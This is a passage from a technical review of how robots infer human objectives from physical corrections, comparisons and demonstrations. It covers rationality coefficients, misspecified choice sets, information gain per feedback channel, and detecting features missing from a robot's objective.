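Suppose a person compares two recordings of the mug, and the lower path scores one point more under their objective. They pick the higher path by mistake. The robot is also considering a rival objective, under which the higher path is better by one point. The mistake multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by

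exp(β × 1)

If the robot assumes β = 1, the person's choice has a probability of 0.27 under the true objective and 0.73 under the rival, so the mistake favors the rival by about 2.7 to 1. If the robot assumes β = 5, the probabilities are 0.007 and 0.993, and the same mistake favors the rival by about 148 to 1. A robot that started out thinking the two objectives equally likely would give the true one a probability of 27 percent with β = 1 and 0.7 percent with β = 5.

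A right answer to a similar question cancels a wrong one, whatever β the robot assumes, but the robot may stop asking before it gets enough right answers. Someone whose real β is 1 will get at least two of three such questions wrong 18 percent of the time. A robot that assumes β = 5 will then put the odds in favor of the wrong objective at 148 to 1 or higher, and will have little reason to ask again.

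Underestimating β does less harm than overestimating it. If the person's real β is 5 and the robot assumes 1, the robot needs five right answers to reach the odds that one answer should have given it. That wastes the person's time, but the robot still ends up with the right objective.

The update rule for pushes doesn't mention β because its derivation leaves the coefficient at 1. If we put it back, the rule becomes

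new weights = old weights + α × β × (change in features)

A designer who chooses a step size for pushes is therefore also choosing how far to trust them.

### Fitting β for each channel

Researchers have mostly left β at 1 or used one fixed value for every channel. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters for complete demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which the person chooses the point at which the robot should halt. They did not test pushes. All the main experiments used grid worlds, where a simulated robot moves between coloured squares and the objective assigns a value to each colour.

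To fit β, the researchers gave simulated people four known objectives and asked for five pieces of feedback serving each one. The robot also knew these objectives, so it could see how often a person fell short and choose the β that made their feedback most probable. It then used the fitted β to learn an unknown objective from five more pieces of feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, a fitted β led to significantly better behaviour than β = 1, and did about as well as the true value.

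The known objective is needed because feedback alone can't separate β from the size of the rewards. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves every predicted choice the same. A β of 2 for pushes and 4 for comparisons would therefore be meaningful only if both referred to rewards on the same scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for reward models of language-model responses, and avoids the problem by adding judgements of single responses against two fixed thresholds.

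Ghosal and colleagues also found that assuming too high a β did much more harm than assuming too low a one, and they offer three propositions to explain it:

1. If the person always chooses the best option, the true objective is a best explanation of their choices, whatever β the robot assumes.
2. The higher the assumed β, the more confident the robot becomes.
3. If the person chooses a worse option, the probability of that choice under the true objective shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

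The first proposition is too strong, because a rival objective that favours the same option by a wider margin makes the choice more probable than the true objective does. A weaker version is enough for the argument. In a comparison, a right choice has a probability of at least one half under the true objective and at most one under any rival, so it can never count more than 2 to 1 against the truth, whereas a wrong choice has no such limit. So guessing a low β when unsure is still good advice, although a β that is too low for one channel can still mislead a robot that is deciding which channel to use.

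People's mistakes may not fit the model at any β, so the researchers also simulated three biases. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards. People with what they call an extremal bias judged a route by its most intense moment. Optimistic people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For demonstrations, fitting β helped with myopia and the extremal bias, though often much less than knowing the bias would have, and it didn't help with optimism. For an optimistic person, the best-fitting β varied with their objective, so a value fitted on one objective didn't carry over to the next. When the optimism was extreme, every candidate objective explained the behaviour about equally badly.

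Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five objectives, using controls that made the robot slip during demonstrations. For each objective, the researchers fitted β on data from the other four. This improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Because the study had only seven participants and deliberately made demonstrations difficult, it shows that using one default β for both channels can fail, but not how much β usually differs between them.

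This calibration would be easy to repeat with pushes. In the ten-person study of the learning arm, the experimenters had already shown everyone the motion they wanted, as calibration requires. However, calibration assumes that people pursue an assigned objective in the same way as their own. Someone copying a path they have just seen may push more carefully than someone reaching across a kitchen counter.

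### "This far" or "as far as I could"

Even with the right β, the robot can be wrong about what else the person could have done. How far someone can push an arm depends on their reach and strength and on the arm's stiffness. Suppose a person can lower the mug by at most 5 centimetres, and pushes it down that far. The robot is deciding between two objectives, one with a target of 5 centimetres down and the other with a target of 20. Each objective deducts a point for every 5 centimetres between the mug and its target, and β is 1.

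| Pushes the robot thinks were possible | Probability if they want 5 cm | Probability if they want 20 cm | Odds for 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 cm | 0.52 | 0.03 | 16 to 1 |
| 0 or 5 cm | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 to 1 |

A robot that believes the person could have pushed further concludes that they want the mug where they stopped. If it instead knows that they pushed as far as they could, it can't tell whether they wanted the mug there or even lower, but it still learns that they want it lower than it was.

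The update rule happens to avoid the mistaken conclusion because its shortcut never compares a push with larger ones. A short push changes the weights only a little, so a person with half the strength needs about twice as many pushes to teach the same thing.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet was the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes they also saw a cheaper packet infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices. The researchers simulated this kind of error in four grid worlds. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and the robot learned from the demonstration while assuming the person had a different set to choose from. The table shows regret, the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set. A negative figure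 means that the error happened to help.

| The robot's assumed set | Could the person show the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so the typical error did no harm. A few disastrous cases produced the high average in the last row, where regret reached 24.7. In these cases, the person's route was the worst one in the robot's assumed set. For example, a person who had only two bad routes to choose from, both through lava, took the slightly better one. The robot assumed that shorter and safer routes had been available, so it inferred that the person preferred lava and longer routes. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because a larger set is more likely to include something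 worse than what the person did.

Jonnavittula and Losey recommend the opposite, a small set, as their spilled-coffee example showed. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A large set does harm in the coffee example, which falls in the fourth row of the table, where the robot's set is too large and the person can't show the best option. The small set also contains options worse than what the person did, because the robot builds it by adding random slips to the person's motion, leaving out some of the joystick commands, or holding the commands steadier than the person did. It seems that the set should include worse options that the person could have carried out and leave out any that were impossible for them.

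They tested this with ten students, who used a joystick to steer a real robot arm through three tasks designed to be impossible to demonstrate properly. In one task, for example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. Comparing each demonstration with simpler and clumsier alternatives gave more accurate weights than assuming that people could demonstrate anything or considering random slips alone. The robot can't just wait to find out what a person is able to do, because people who are trying to teach well rarely show the worst motions they can make. In one of the researchers' examples, with β at 5, even 50 demonstrations give at most a 29 percent chance of seeing the person flip the cup.

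Neither study used pushes. As the simplest precaution for pushes, the designer can calculate how far a plausible force could move the arm, given its stiffness, and exclude larger movements from the choice set. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still defines the choice set for a correction as every possible change to the trajectory, without limiting it to changes the person could make.

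Another option is to trust the direction of a correction more than its size, as Jin and colleagues do. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses corrections to find the combinations of joint movements in which a robot may adjust its policy, and roughly how large the adjustments should be. The robot then learns the exact amount by trial and error from a reward for completing the task. This suits tasks like fitting a peg into a hole, but a reward for completing the task doesn't measure preferences such as how high someone likes their mug.

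### Errors that lowering β cannot fix

The noisy-rational model assumes that errors are independent, but pressing down on a robot's arm can tilt the mug it holds every time. Suppose each such push counts about 2.7 to 1 in favour of an objective that prefers tilted cups. After five pushes the odds are 148 to 1, the same as after one mistake at β = 5. Halving β only raises the number of pushes needed to reach those odds to ten. Calibration may not help either, because a β fitted with the arm in one posture, or with one joystick, need not hold for another.

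*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who takes a slightly longer route to work four days in a row. If the robot already knows the person wants a short walk, the noisy-rational model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats each day as a separate choice. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that people choose a whole policy, with better policies exponentially more likely, and then stick to it. In a cooking game, their model predicted people's actions far better than the usual model, and the robot could adapt to a player within three minutes. However, the robot knew the game's objective from the start, so the experiment didn't test whether the new model helps a robot learn what someone wants.

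Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how well a robot learns from simulated people with known biases. When the robot treated biased people as noisily rational, it sometimes learned so badly that it would have done better to ignore them and keep its prior. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid world heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see the larger one further off. The robot concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

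They also found that a bias can be useful if the robot knows about it. In a driving simulation with four possible objectives, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically whatever they wanted. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour supplied about one of the two bits needed to identify the objective. Knowing the type of bias, even without its exact strength, was often enough for the robot to do better than it did with the noisy-rational model.

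The remedy for tilted cups, updating one weight at a time, fits this advice because it assumes a particular kind of error instead of lowering β.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds the more basic objection that a person would have to know the value of every option perfectly, and then err at random, to choose exactly as the noisy-rational model says. This doesn't describe well someone who presses on a robot's elbow without knowing what will happen.

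### The case for keeping the model

No model of people will be perfect, so Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in the model affect the objective a robot infers. They first proved that small errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred objective. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose objective is far from the one the robot infers. However, this person would have to deviate from the model at precisely the actions the robot happened to see, which is unlikely in practice.

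They then proved a more encouraging result, under an assumption about how behaviour depends on the objective. Roughly, once making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making chocolate even more rewarding must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the inferred weights is at most a constant times the average mismatch between the model and the person, so any improvement in the model lowers the limit on the error.

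Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the robot had to infer from their play where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's estimate steadily improved as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards the way they really played.

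This is a good reason to keep improving the model, but it doesn't show that the noisy-rational model is already good enough for pushes. If people tilt the mug every time they press on the arm, the mismatch may be large, and then the guarantee allows a large error too. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails. Dragan co-wrote the objections, the reply and the original work on learning from pushes, so the criticism comes largely from people who use the model themselves.

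### Recent attempts to model the errors

Some newer work lets β vary instead of replacing it. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes β depend on the situation. That would suit the operators in Zhao and colleagues' study, whose consistency varied across the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward and a varying β together, but must fix part of the formula for β in advance to get a unique answer.

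In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) set a separate β for every comparison. They trained language models on simulated preferences in which three out of four answers showed a known cognitive bias, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a simple one. With any fixed β, the trained model gave the unbiased answer only about 1.7 percent of the time. This is expected because any positive β counts the majority's choice as evidence in its favour. When a second language model judged how biased each choice looked, and a formula lowered β accordingly, the figure rose to 67.6 percent. Results improved almost not at all for the kinds of bias that the second model could barely recognise. A robot that adjusted β for each push would likewise need some way to recognise a clumsy one.

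A robot may not be able to learn how to allow for human error from the feedback alone. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who sometimes choose by habit without paying attention. It proves that any candidate reward can explain a set of comparisons perfectly, given suitable assumptions about people's attention and habits, so more comparisons of the same kind would not settle which explanation is right.

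Work on robots has moved more slowly. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) combines several channels but writes the model with a single β. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests its method against separate kinds of simulated error, including short-sighted judgements, skipped questions and accidentally flipped labels. These tests show how well the method withstands such errors, but not how often people make them. For pushes, Ngui and colleagues point to StROL, which adjusts the learning rule so that noisy or clumsy corrections are less likely to distort what the robot learns.

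Wang and Fitzgerald come closest to an error model for corrections made by real people. Their method learns one value function from when people stepped in and another from how people changed the path, so a badly timed correction need not distort what the robot learns from the path. However, the robot weights the two equally when it infers the person's goal, and the method doesn't measure which is more reliable.

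## Which channel tells the robot most, and at what cost to the person?

Reliability is only part of what makes feedback useful. A comparison gives the robot at most one bit of information, however reliable the person is. A push can go in many directions, so the robot can learn much more from one good push, but the person also has more ways to get it wrong. Information gain accounts for both effects in a single measure.

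### Bits per push and bits per minute

As with comparisons, information gain is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will do, minus the uncertainty that human error would leave even if the robot knew the person's objective.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot considers eight objectives equally likely, and each calls for a push in a different direction. Before anyone touches the arm, all eight pushes are equally likely, so the robot's uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. People push in the right direction 90 percent of the time and spread their errors evenly over the other seven directions. The uncertainty due to error is then

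−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ (0.1 / 7) = 0.75 bits

and the gain is 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 bits. If people push correctly only 40 percent of the time, the gain falls to 0.34 bits. For a comparison, suppose four of the objectives favour one recording and four favour the other. If people answer correctly 90 percent of the time, the gain is 0.53 bits. A push has to be right about 48 percent of the time to match that.

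Counting the person's time changes how the channels compare. Suppose a push takes 2 seconds, or 15 if the person has to watch the whole run to be ready, and watching two recordings takes 20.

| Feedback | Bits each | Bits per minute, counting only the push | Bits per minute, counting the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, right 90% of the time | 2.25 | 67.5 | 9.0 |
| Push, right 40% of the time | 0.34 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
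| Comparison, right 90% of the time | 0.53 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The accurate push ranks first in every column, but the clumsy push and the comparison swap ranks from each column to the next. Which column applies depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. A push takes 2 seconds of someone's time if they are eating breakfast beside the robot, but the whole run if they have to watch it.

For a given accuracy, a push gives the robot the least information when errors are spread evenly across the wrong directions. If everyone who misses pushes one direction clockwise of the right one, and the robot knows this, then even a push that is right only 40 percent of the time gives 2.03 bits, because it leaves only two possible objectives. But the robot calculates the gain from its own model of people. If it assumes they are right 90 percent of the time when they are right only 40 percent of the time,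 it will expect 2.25 bits from each push and become confident in wrong objectives, which is the harm of overestimating β.

How much the robot learns from a push also depends on the choice set. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* treats a correction as a choice between the corrected path and the original one. A robot that interprets a push this way learns only that the person prefers the corrected path to the original, which is no more than it would learn from a comparison of the same two paths.

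### What no amount of pushing reveals

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the channels with a small grid world in which a robot has to get past a rug. The objective has three weights, for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. A demonstration of the whole route is evidence about all three, because the person could have gone somewhere else. A correction is evidence about the rug but not about the goal, because every corrected path still ends at the goal.

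With the mug, too, the usual grounding keeps the plan's start and end, so every path the robot considers finishes at the same spot on the table. The feature for reaching that spot has the same value on every path, so the update rule never changes its weight, however many times the person pushes. If the person wanted the mug by the sink, pushing would not show the robot that, but a comparison could if the two recordings ended in different places.

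Even with unlimited data from people who behave exactly as the robot's model predicts, a channel can leave the robot unsure what a person wants, because it cannot tell apart two objectives that would produce the same data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which objectives are indistinguishable under these conditions for demonstrations and for several kinds of comparison.

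For example, any objective could be changed to add 5 points for lifting the mug and subtract 5 for setting it down. If every trip includes both, every total stays the same, so comparing complete trips can't reveal the change. Comparing short clips can, because a clip may end while the mug is still in the air.

Demonstrations also can't distinguish some objectives that comparisons can. Suppose that setting the mug down quickly spills coffee one time in ten. One objective deducts 10 points for each spill, and another deducts 1 point for every quick landing, whether or not coffee spills. Both deduct an average of 1 point per quick landing, so a person with either objective would behave the same way. Asking the person to compare recordings of two quick landings, one with a spill and one without, would show which objective they have.

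Skalse and colleagues also find that noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones. Someone who always picks the better recording reveals only the order of the recordings. If they instead follow the noisy-rational model, they make more mistakes when the scores are close, so a robot that knows β can work out the difference in scores from how often they pick the worse recording. In practice, the robot would have to ask the same question many times, and people's errors would have to fit the model exactly.

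Much of this ambiguity is harmless while the robot's surroundings stay the same, because objectives that lead to the same best behaviour are equally good for planning it. The ambiguity matters when the surroundings change. If a fuller cup spills on half of quick landings, the first objective deducts an average of 5 points per quick landing, while the second still deducts 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that an objective learned from demonstrations can be wrong by any amount when actions have different consequences from those in training. The proof assumes that the objective can score both an action and its outcome.

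They did not analyse pushes, but *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching* analyses corrections in a simpler setting, where the objective is a weighted sum of features and nobody makes mistakes. With unlimited feedback of one kind, comparisons narrow down the possible objectives most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons do better than corrections because they can pair any two paths, whereas a corrected path always starts where the original did.

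The paper also proves that unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the weights undetermined if the person gives it all in one environment. In a kitchen without a laptop, for instance, no path goes nearer to a laptop than any other, so no feedback can reveal how much the person minds the robot passing near one. The paper's teaching method therefore picks a few informative environments first, then the feedback to give in each. In tests on layouts the robot had never seen, objectives taught this way led to almost perfect behaviour whichever channel the simulated teacher used, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did not. Skalse and colleagues likewise expect more from varying the environment than from mixing channels, because most of the channels they studied have similar gaps.

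### Letting the robot choose the channel

Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot choose what kind of feedback to ask for by estimating the information gain from each channel and subtracting a penalty for the person's time. They tested this in grid worlds with demonstrations and comparisons. (A demonstration is a takeover that lasts the whole task.) The robot made ten requests, each time choosing the one it expected to rule out the most objectives. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. A robot that could use both ended up with lower regret than one limited to demonstrations, and reached that level in fewer requests than one limited to comparisons.

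This supported an approach that other researchers had already built into their robots. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), for example, the robot starts from demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching* also found that demonstrations narrow down the objective fastest when the teacher can give only five pieces of feedback, because each demonstration shows that one path is better than many alternatives.

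The simulated people made no errors in either set of simulations. When Ghosal and colleagues added errors, the order changed. Demonstrations gave the most information when people were highly reliable, but comparisons gave more when people were less reliable, even though β was the same for both types of feedback.

The eight-direction example shows how this can happen with pushes. Suppose the right choice always scores one point more than each alternative, in both pushes and comparisons. At β = 3, people push correctly 74 percent of the time and answer comparisons correctly 95 percent of the time, and a push gives 1.45 bits while a comparison gives 0.72. At β = 1, those rates fall to 28 and 73 percent, and a comparison gives more information than a push, 0.16 bits compared with 0.12.

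Ghosal and colleagues explain their result with a toy problem in which most of the things a person could demonstrate reveal little about the objective. Someone who acts almost at random will usually pick one of these. In a comparison, the robot can instead offer two options that reveal a lot. But it has to guess which feature to ask about, and if there are many features it will often guess wrong. Ghosal and colleagues also point out that some biases don't affect comparisons at all. A person who misjudges how the robot will move may demonstrate badly, but they can still judge two motions that have already happened. The same ought to hold for someone who can't predict how an arm will give way when they press on it.

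They conclude that always using demonstrations followed by comparisons is not enough, and that the robot needs a good estimate of β for each channel before it can choose well. In one simulation, where β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, using the correct values to choose the questions made a large difference, apart from the effect of using them to interpret the answers.

The robot in *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) can ask for a demonstration, a correction to a path it has shown, a comparison, or a yes-or-no verdict on a single path. *INQUIRE* tests it with a simulated teacher on four problems. In three of them, the robot asked for one demonstration and then mostly for comparisons. In the fourth, which involved estimating eight weights directly, demonstrations were unavailable, and the robot asked for corrections in its first 14 to 18 requests and for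 comparisons after that.

On average, this robot learned better than robots that used a single type of feedback or followed the fixed recipe. Its advantage was clearest when every request had to start from the same situation, where a second demonstration would only repeat the first. However, Fitzgerald and colleagues set β to 20 for all four types, so the robot did not account for the possibility that a correction might be harder to get right than a comparison. That difference is the one that matters in Ghosal and colleagues' results.

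### Learning from several channels at once

A robot may not get to choose the channel, because people will push it, stop it or talk to it as they please. In principle, it can easily combine evidence from different channels. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the feedback under each candidate objective, using the appropriate choice set, grounding and β for each piece. If a push favours the low-mug objective by 3 to 1 and a later comparison favours it by 2 to 1, together they favour it by 6 to 1. This assumes that the person's errors in the two channels are independent.

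*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) combines these channels without giving the robot a list of features. A neural network learns to score positions of the arm and objects directly. For each demonstration or correction, the robot generates slightly altered versions of what the person did and trains the network to score the original higher. The network also trains on rankings of the robot's own motions.

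They first tested the method with 15 simulated people, who taught an arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Each person gave six pieces of feedback. Corrections alone led to lower regret than comparisons or demonstrations alone, and an even mix of all three did significantly better than any one or two of them. This is some of the most direct evidence that corrections can teach more than comparisons. However, the researchers note that the robot received all its demonstrations before it updated, whereas corrections came one after another, so each could address what the robot still had wrong. Some of the benefit of corrections may therefore come from taking turns.

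Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm. Five taught it to carry a cup low, five to keep its distance from them, and five to scoop and pour. Each person tried four learning methods and gave each one six pieces of feedback. The unified method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. Two of the other methods received six demonstrations each, and the third received two demonstrations and four preferences. The unified method had lower regret than all three other methods on the distance task and lower regret than two of them on the other tasks. Participants rated it the best learner, but they didn't find it significantly easier to give feedback to or clearly like using several types of feedback. It's hard to say how much mixing feedback types helped, because the methods also differed in how they learned. Teaching and training took about 10 minutes for the unified method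 and more than 15 for two of the others, which may have affected the ratings.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* reports less encouraging results for mixing feedback types. It compares six types of simulated feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving. The six are ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that assign a value to a group of similar situations, and comparisons between two such descriptions. Other types matched or beat comparisons in many environments. Descriptions generally did best and were the least sensitive to noise, though demonstrations did best in one swimming task.

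Averaging the objectives learned from all six types of feedback matched the best single type in one environment, but in another it did no better than the average single type. The researchers found some early evidence that choosing a few types works better than using all six.

Objectives learned from demonstrations and corrections matched the true one less closely than those learned from the other channels, but they sometimes led to very good behaviour. That fits Skalse and colleagues' analysis, which shows that the same actions can be best under quite different objectives. A channel's ranking can therefore depend on whether a study measures the objective or the behaviour.

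We can learn little from these results about pushes on a robot's arm, because a "correction" here is a stretch of motion that an expert policy produces from the same starting point, which is closer to a takeover. The researchers used 10,000 pieces of feedback per type, far more than anyone would give a robot at home. They acknowledge that real people would find it hard to give descriptions of this kind.

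### What feedback costs people

Dividing by seconds, as in the table above, treats all of a person's time as equally tiring. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, instead measured mental workload and usability in a user study with two tasks. They grouped ways of teaching a machine into showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating. Evaluating was the most mentally demanding and least usable of the four, while showing and categorizing were the least demanding and most usable.

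A demonstration is a form of showing, and a comparison is a form of sorting. A push is harder to classify because the person shows the robot a better path but first has to evaluate the one it is following. Showing and evaluating came out at opposite ends for mental workload. Measures of mental workload also leave out the physical effort of pressing on an arm, which varies with the arm's stiffness. Participants in the ten-person study of the learning arm rated how much effort corrections took, but they had no comparisons or spoken corrections to rate against pushes.

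The cost figures that robots use in simulations are mostly guesses. Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned a cost of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes-or-no verdict, as an example of how a designer might set them. With these costs, their robot asked for many more yes-or-no verdicts. It divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost, so a demonstration is penalized only 1.9 times as much as a verdict, although its assigned cost is four times as high. Ghosal and colleagues left costs for future work.

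People may not notice which channel makes the best use of their effort. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, had people teach a real robot to play cup-and-ball, a game of catching a ball on a string in a cup. They gave some feedback as star ratings for single attempts and some as comparisons between two attempts. The robot learned faster from comparisons, but people's experience of the two systems did not differ significantly. Because each type of feedback had its own learning algorithm, the researchers ran a follow-up study, which confirmed that the difference in learning speed came from how well people gave the feedback.

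Very few studies compare real pushes with comparisons directly. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, found little discussion of which type of interaction to choose for a given problem. Since then, Mehta and Losey have compared corrections alone with comparisons alone, but only with simulated people. Their real participants used both within a single method. Hindemith and colleagues used real people and a real robot but no pushes. Ghosal and colleagues' seven participants gave demonstrations and comparisons in a grid world. The accuracies and times in the worked example are invented because no experiment has measured them for both channels with the same people, robot arm and task.

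### The choice of channel as evidence

When people can choose how to object, their choice is itself informative. Jeon and colleagues call it the meta-choice and model it with the noisy-rational formula:

P(channel) ∝ exp(β₀ × expected reward of what the person can achieve through that channel)

Here β₀ measures how carefully the person chooses between channels, as opposed to how well they use the one they pick.

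Suppose the robot is about to carry the mug over a laptop, and the person can either push the arm or switch the robot off. The best push they can manage still takes the mug over a corner of the laptop, which loses 3 points. Switching off avoids that penalty but leaves the mug undelivered, so it scores zero. If delivery is worth 5 points, pushing scores 2. If delivery is worth only 1 point, pushing scores −2. With β₀ at 1, the person pushes with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, so a push favours the higher value for delivery by about 7 to 1. The robot learns this from the person's choice to push rather than switch off, and couldn't learn it from the direction of the push, because every path a push can produce ends with the mug delivered.

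Jeon and colleagues simulated a similar situation in a grid world with lava. When every available correction led through lava, simulated people tended to switch the robot off, and a robot that took the meta-choice into account became more certain that lava was bad. When a good correction was available and people used it, the robot learned that reaching the goal was important. In both cases, this robot had lower regret than one that ignored the meta-choice, and the advantage grew with β₀.

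The assumption can also mislead the robot. If the simulated people chose between channels at random and the robot assumed they had chosen carefully, its beliefs ended up far from what the evidence justified and its regret was high. When people chose with at least moderate care, an error in β₀ distorted its beliefs much less. Real people have many reasons for choosing a channel. A person may push the arm because the switch is out of reach, or because they don't know there is a switch. Jeon and colleagues suggest adding the person's effort to the model, which would account for the switch being out of reach but not for the person being unaware of it.

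Mehta and Losey's user study happens to include a real meta-choice. With two of the rival methods, participants could have corrected part of the robot's motion instead of demonstrating the whole task again. They chose to keep demonstrating because, after two demonstrations, the robot was still far from what they wanted. A robot that took this choice into account could have inferred that its whole plan was wrong, not just one stretch of it.

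## What if the robot cannot represent the reason for a correction?

Sometimes a robot's plan is wrong for a reason that none of its features represent. Suppose the robot is carrying the mug over a laptop, and its objective has features for the mug's height and tilt but none for laptops. The person pushes the arm sideways. The arm sinks a little as it gives way, so the height feature falls by 0.10. With α at 1, the rule for learning from pushes lowers the height weight by 0.10, and the robot replans a lower path that still crosses the laptop. If the person pushes again, the robot lowers the mug further.

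The remedies for accidental changes don't help here. Updating one weight at a time changes the weight on height, and a Kalman filter can represent only mixtures of height and tilt. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out that such methods infer which objective is right without checking whether any of them is. In their example, a person pushes the arm away from their body, and a robot with no feature for distance from people learns to move closer to the table.

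### Checking whether any feature fits

If every objective the robot can represent makes a push look like a random act, the right objective is probably not among them. One way to detect this is to estimate the rationality coefficient β together with the weights, instead of fixing it in advance. A low β for every set of weights is then a warning. But this takes too long while someone is pushing, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut based on effort. They ask whether the person could have produced the same change in the robot's features with a gentler push:

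estimated β = k / (2λ × (effort of the push − least effort giving the same feature change))

Effort here is the square of the force, λ is the weight on effort, and k is the number of independent directions in which the person can apply force.

Suppose the person pushes the arm with 10 newtons sideways and 2 newtons downwards. If the robot measures only height and tilt, 2 newtons straight down would have had the same effect. The actual effort is 104 and the least effort is 4, so with k at 3 and λ at 1, the estimate is 3/200, or 0.015. Someone who wants the mug lower might instead push with 10 newtons downwards and 2 sideways. The actual effort is still 104, but the least effort is now 100, so the estimate is 3/8, or 0.375. Most of the effort in the first push would have been wasted if the person wanted to lower the mug, so they were probably trying to do something else.

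To find out what counts as a low estimate, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a real robot arm that was carrying a cup, each time telling them to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from their body. The arm didn't learn during these runs. Afterwards, they computed β for each push several times, assuming a different set of features for the robot each time. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person meant to correct. Without that feature, the estimates clustered near zero, but the push still changed other features enough to teach the robot something false.

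From these data, the robot can calculate t, the probability that a new push was about something it can represent. The update rule becomes

new weights = old weights + α × t × (change in features)

If t is 1, this is the ordinary rule. If t is 0.1, the sideways push lowers the height weight by 0.01 instead of 0.10. (The new weights also appear in the formula for t, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically.)

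*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the method and its user study. Twelve people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β got significantly closer to the desired motion than one that treated every push as reliable (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less. When the robot had the feature, the two did equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, but they didn't rate it as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This fits the method, which limits wrong learning but doesn't teach the robot the missing feature.

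The 2020 paper also applies the idea to complete demonstrations and reports a case in which the warning fails. Twelve people moved the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, the table and the laptop, but not for people. From one starting position, no objective fitted the demonstrations, and the estimated β was low, as it should be. From another, some people's routes also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting it.

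The opposite error also occurred. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's height feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the best route by that measure dropped straight down. A single demonstration therefore looked poorly explained even though the robot had the right feature, but all 12 demonstrations together were enough to identify it.

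Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of people. This is a serious problem for pushes, because a person who wants the mug lower but presses on the arm at an awkward angle also wastes effort and gets a low β. Ghosal's group took a low β to mean that the person is unreliable, while Bobu's group takes it to mean that the robot's list of features is too short. The robot should learn less from the push in either case, but it should ask for a new feature only if its list is too short.

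### Teaching the robot what is missing

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020, presented in 2021), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had the robot act on this warning by asking the person to teach it the missing feature when the estimated β falls below a threshold. The robot could instead ask for demonstrations of the whole task, but a demonstration has to teach it both what matters and how much it matters relative to everything else.

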